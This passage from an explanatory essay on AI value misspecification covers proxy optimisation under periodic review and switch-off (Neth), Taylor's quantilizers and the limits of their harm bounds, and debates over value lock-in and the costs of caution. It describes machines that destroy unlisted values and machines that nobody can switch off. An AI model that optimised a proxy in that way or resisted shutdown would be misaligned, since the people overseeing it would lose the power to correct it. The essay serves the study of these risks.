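$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is roughly how much value people would gain by spending a little more of the available resources on it.

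Suppose the world of happiness and beauty starts at $(2, 4)$, which uses all the resources and gives a total of 6. Here an extra bit of beauty takes four times as many resources as an extra bit of happiness, so happiness has four times the sensitivity. A proxy that counts only happiness raises the total at first, because the machine gains about four units of happiness for each unit of beauty it gives up. The total peaks at about 6.64, when both are about 3.32, then falls back to 6 at $(4, 2)$ and ends at about 4.25. So people are better off than at the start if they stop the machine before happiness reaches 4.

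Theorem 3 generalises the first part of this story. If every attribute in the proxy has a strictly higher sensitivity than every attribute left out, then close to the starting point any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. Proposition 4 adds regular reviews, at which people choose a new proxy or switch the machine off. If the machine moves at a speed of at most $\varepsilon$ and people review it at intervals of $\delta$, it moves at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between reviews. People are sure to gain as long as this distance is short enough to keep the machine in the region where Theorem 3 holds. A machine that works ten times as fast therefore needs reviews ten times as often.

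These results assume that the machine wastes nothing, so it reduces beauty only as much as it must to raise happiness. Without this assumption, it might destroy much of the beauty at once for a negligible gain in happiness. Proposition 3 shows that people who want the best guarantee against such a machine should switch it off immediately, and so gain nothing from it.

In Proposition 5, people revise the proxy at each review to cover only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others constant. Under the compactness condition and some assumptions about diminishing returns, the world then approaches the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute, and how much each one matters, at every stage. People who could do that would hardly need a proxy. People also can't include an attribute that nobody has identified, however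 sensitive it is.

Neth considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, pursue it until life seems to be getting worse, then stop and try to build a better one. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse overall. The strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things might get worse from the start, but it keeps a decline from continuing. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, and perhaps for AI systems that let people switch them off.

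He admits that even the direction of change can be hard to see. A council might drain a swamp and learn only ten years later, during a flood, that the swamp had been protecting the town. Life might also get worse because of a drought unrelated to the council's plan. He also suggests using several proxies and checking that all of them are doing well, though they could all miss the same thing. Revision helps least in that case, because people will stop because of a loss only if they care about it.

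### Pursuing the list less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a machine called a "quantilizer" that doesn't seek the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. The quantilizer starts with options weighted by how likely a person would be to choose them. It ranks them by their proxy score and picks at random, using the same weights, from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

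Let $\gamma(a)$ be the chance that a person would choose option $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does that the list fails to mention. Selecting from the best fraction $q$ can make an option at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. If harms are never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary choice. This limit holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to identify the missing value first.

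At the railway junction with 20 switches and about a million settings, a maximizer always chooses the crash if the description wrongly ranks it first. If ordinary choices are spread evenly over the settings, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses it about once in 100,000 attempts. According to *when to use quantilization*, subtracting points for unusual options doesn't give the same protection. A machine that maximizes the adjusted score still tends to settle on a single option, which may be disastrous.

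The limit is much weaker for harms that people often cause. If one ordinary development plan in ten drains a swamp, every plan in the top tenth might drain one. *when to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that people may forget to list some harms but shouldn't forget the ones they often cause. This assumption fails when people don't recognize a common practice as harmful. For example, a quantilizer that started from the ordinary choices of wealthy Romans would buy slaves.

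Taylor's guarantee is also limited to harms. Suppose some teachers inspire their pupils in ways that no test measures, others discourage them, and the two effects roughly cancel out across all teachers. A school that picks at random from the tenth of teachers whose pupils score best might get mostly the discouraging ones. If unlisted effects can be very good as well as very bad, only exact imitation of people still guarantees anything about the overall result.

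Another difficulty is that some harms arise from a combination of choices. Suppose a species of frog lives in two swamps and dies out only if both are drained. If ordinary councils decide independently and drain each swamp one time in ten, the frog dies out one time in a hundred. Two quantilizers with $q = 0.1$, one for each swamp, might drain both every time, which would make the loss a hundred times as likely. A single quantilizer choosing both plans together would make it at most ten times as likely, but it would have to treat a long series of decisions as one.

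*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy set of options would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering $q$ may repeatedly seem to improve the results until it causes a disaster, perhaps suddenly.

### Keeping later revision possible

People can correct an omission only if they still have the power to do so when they discover it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns against "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon harden. In his main historical example, many schools of thought competed in ancient China, but by the Song dynasty the culture had become much harder to change. He thinks AI could make some ideas influential for millions of years, and advises people to leave later generations free to choose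 differently.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill offers no measure of how changeable a society is, and that MacAskill elsewhere describes the present as a single global culture. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill neglects institutions. China's competing schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire controlled the country, so someone who wants values to stay open should ask which institutions prevent empires and protect variety, preferably without war. Schliesser doubts that technology naturally makes values uniform, since writing greatly increased the variety of ideas. He also asks who gave MacAskill's movement the authority to shape humanity's future values, given that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting lock-in came from conquest.

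These are good reasons to doubt that the present is a uniquely important moment. The advice to avoid irreversible steps needs much less support, because it applies whenever some steps, such as exterminating a species or building a machine that nobody can switch off, are hard to undo. Schliesser's point about institutions makes the advice more practical. An open list is little use without courts, elections or a free press through which people can object to it.

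In a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe to the Future*, Stein notes that openness is a controversial value and that later generations might regret it. A religious community that wants its scripture to bind its grandchildren, for example, would see an instruction to keep everything open as a rejection of its values. Stein still considers openness the most prudent way to respect future people.

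### The costs of caution

Caution tends to favour what already exists. Suppose Neth's world starts with happiness at 3 and no beauty. A machine that must hold beauty constant will raise happiness to about 4.25 and leave beauty at zero for ever, although a total of 6.64 is possible. Neth mentions Chesterton's fence, whose moral is that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. This is sensible advice about most fences, but a fence may have been built to keep slaves in, and they would remain captive while its purpose was investigated.

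Delaying action until a description is more complete can also harm people. Stein writes that the present extent of severe poverty, and of people's lack of healthcare and education, is indefensible on any moral theory. Suppose a health ministry could delay a programme for a year to look for values its plan ignores, and 1,000 people would die because of the delay. If the review has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a mistake that would kill 10,000 people, it saves 500 lives on average, which is fewer than the delay loses, so the ministry should go ahead without it. If the mistake would kill 100,000, the review saves 5,000 lives on average and is worth the delay. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the 5 per cent. The ministry might also be able to start in one district and stop if something went wrong, which would put far fewer lives at risk from either delay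 or a mistake.

An open list can also change for the worse. Madison wanted to add rights to the Constitution, but he was unwilling to reconsider its whole structure because he doubted that people would stop at a safe point. He proposed only changes that he thought could win two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Prohibition still met these thresholds in 1919, and the states repealed it in 1933.

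High thresholds also protect bad existing arrangements. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, and any nine states could block a constitutional amendment. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war. A lower threshold might have allowed abolition sooner, but it would also have made it easier for a later majority to bring slavery back.
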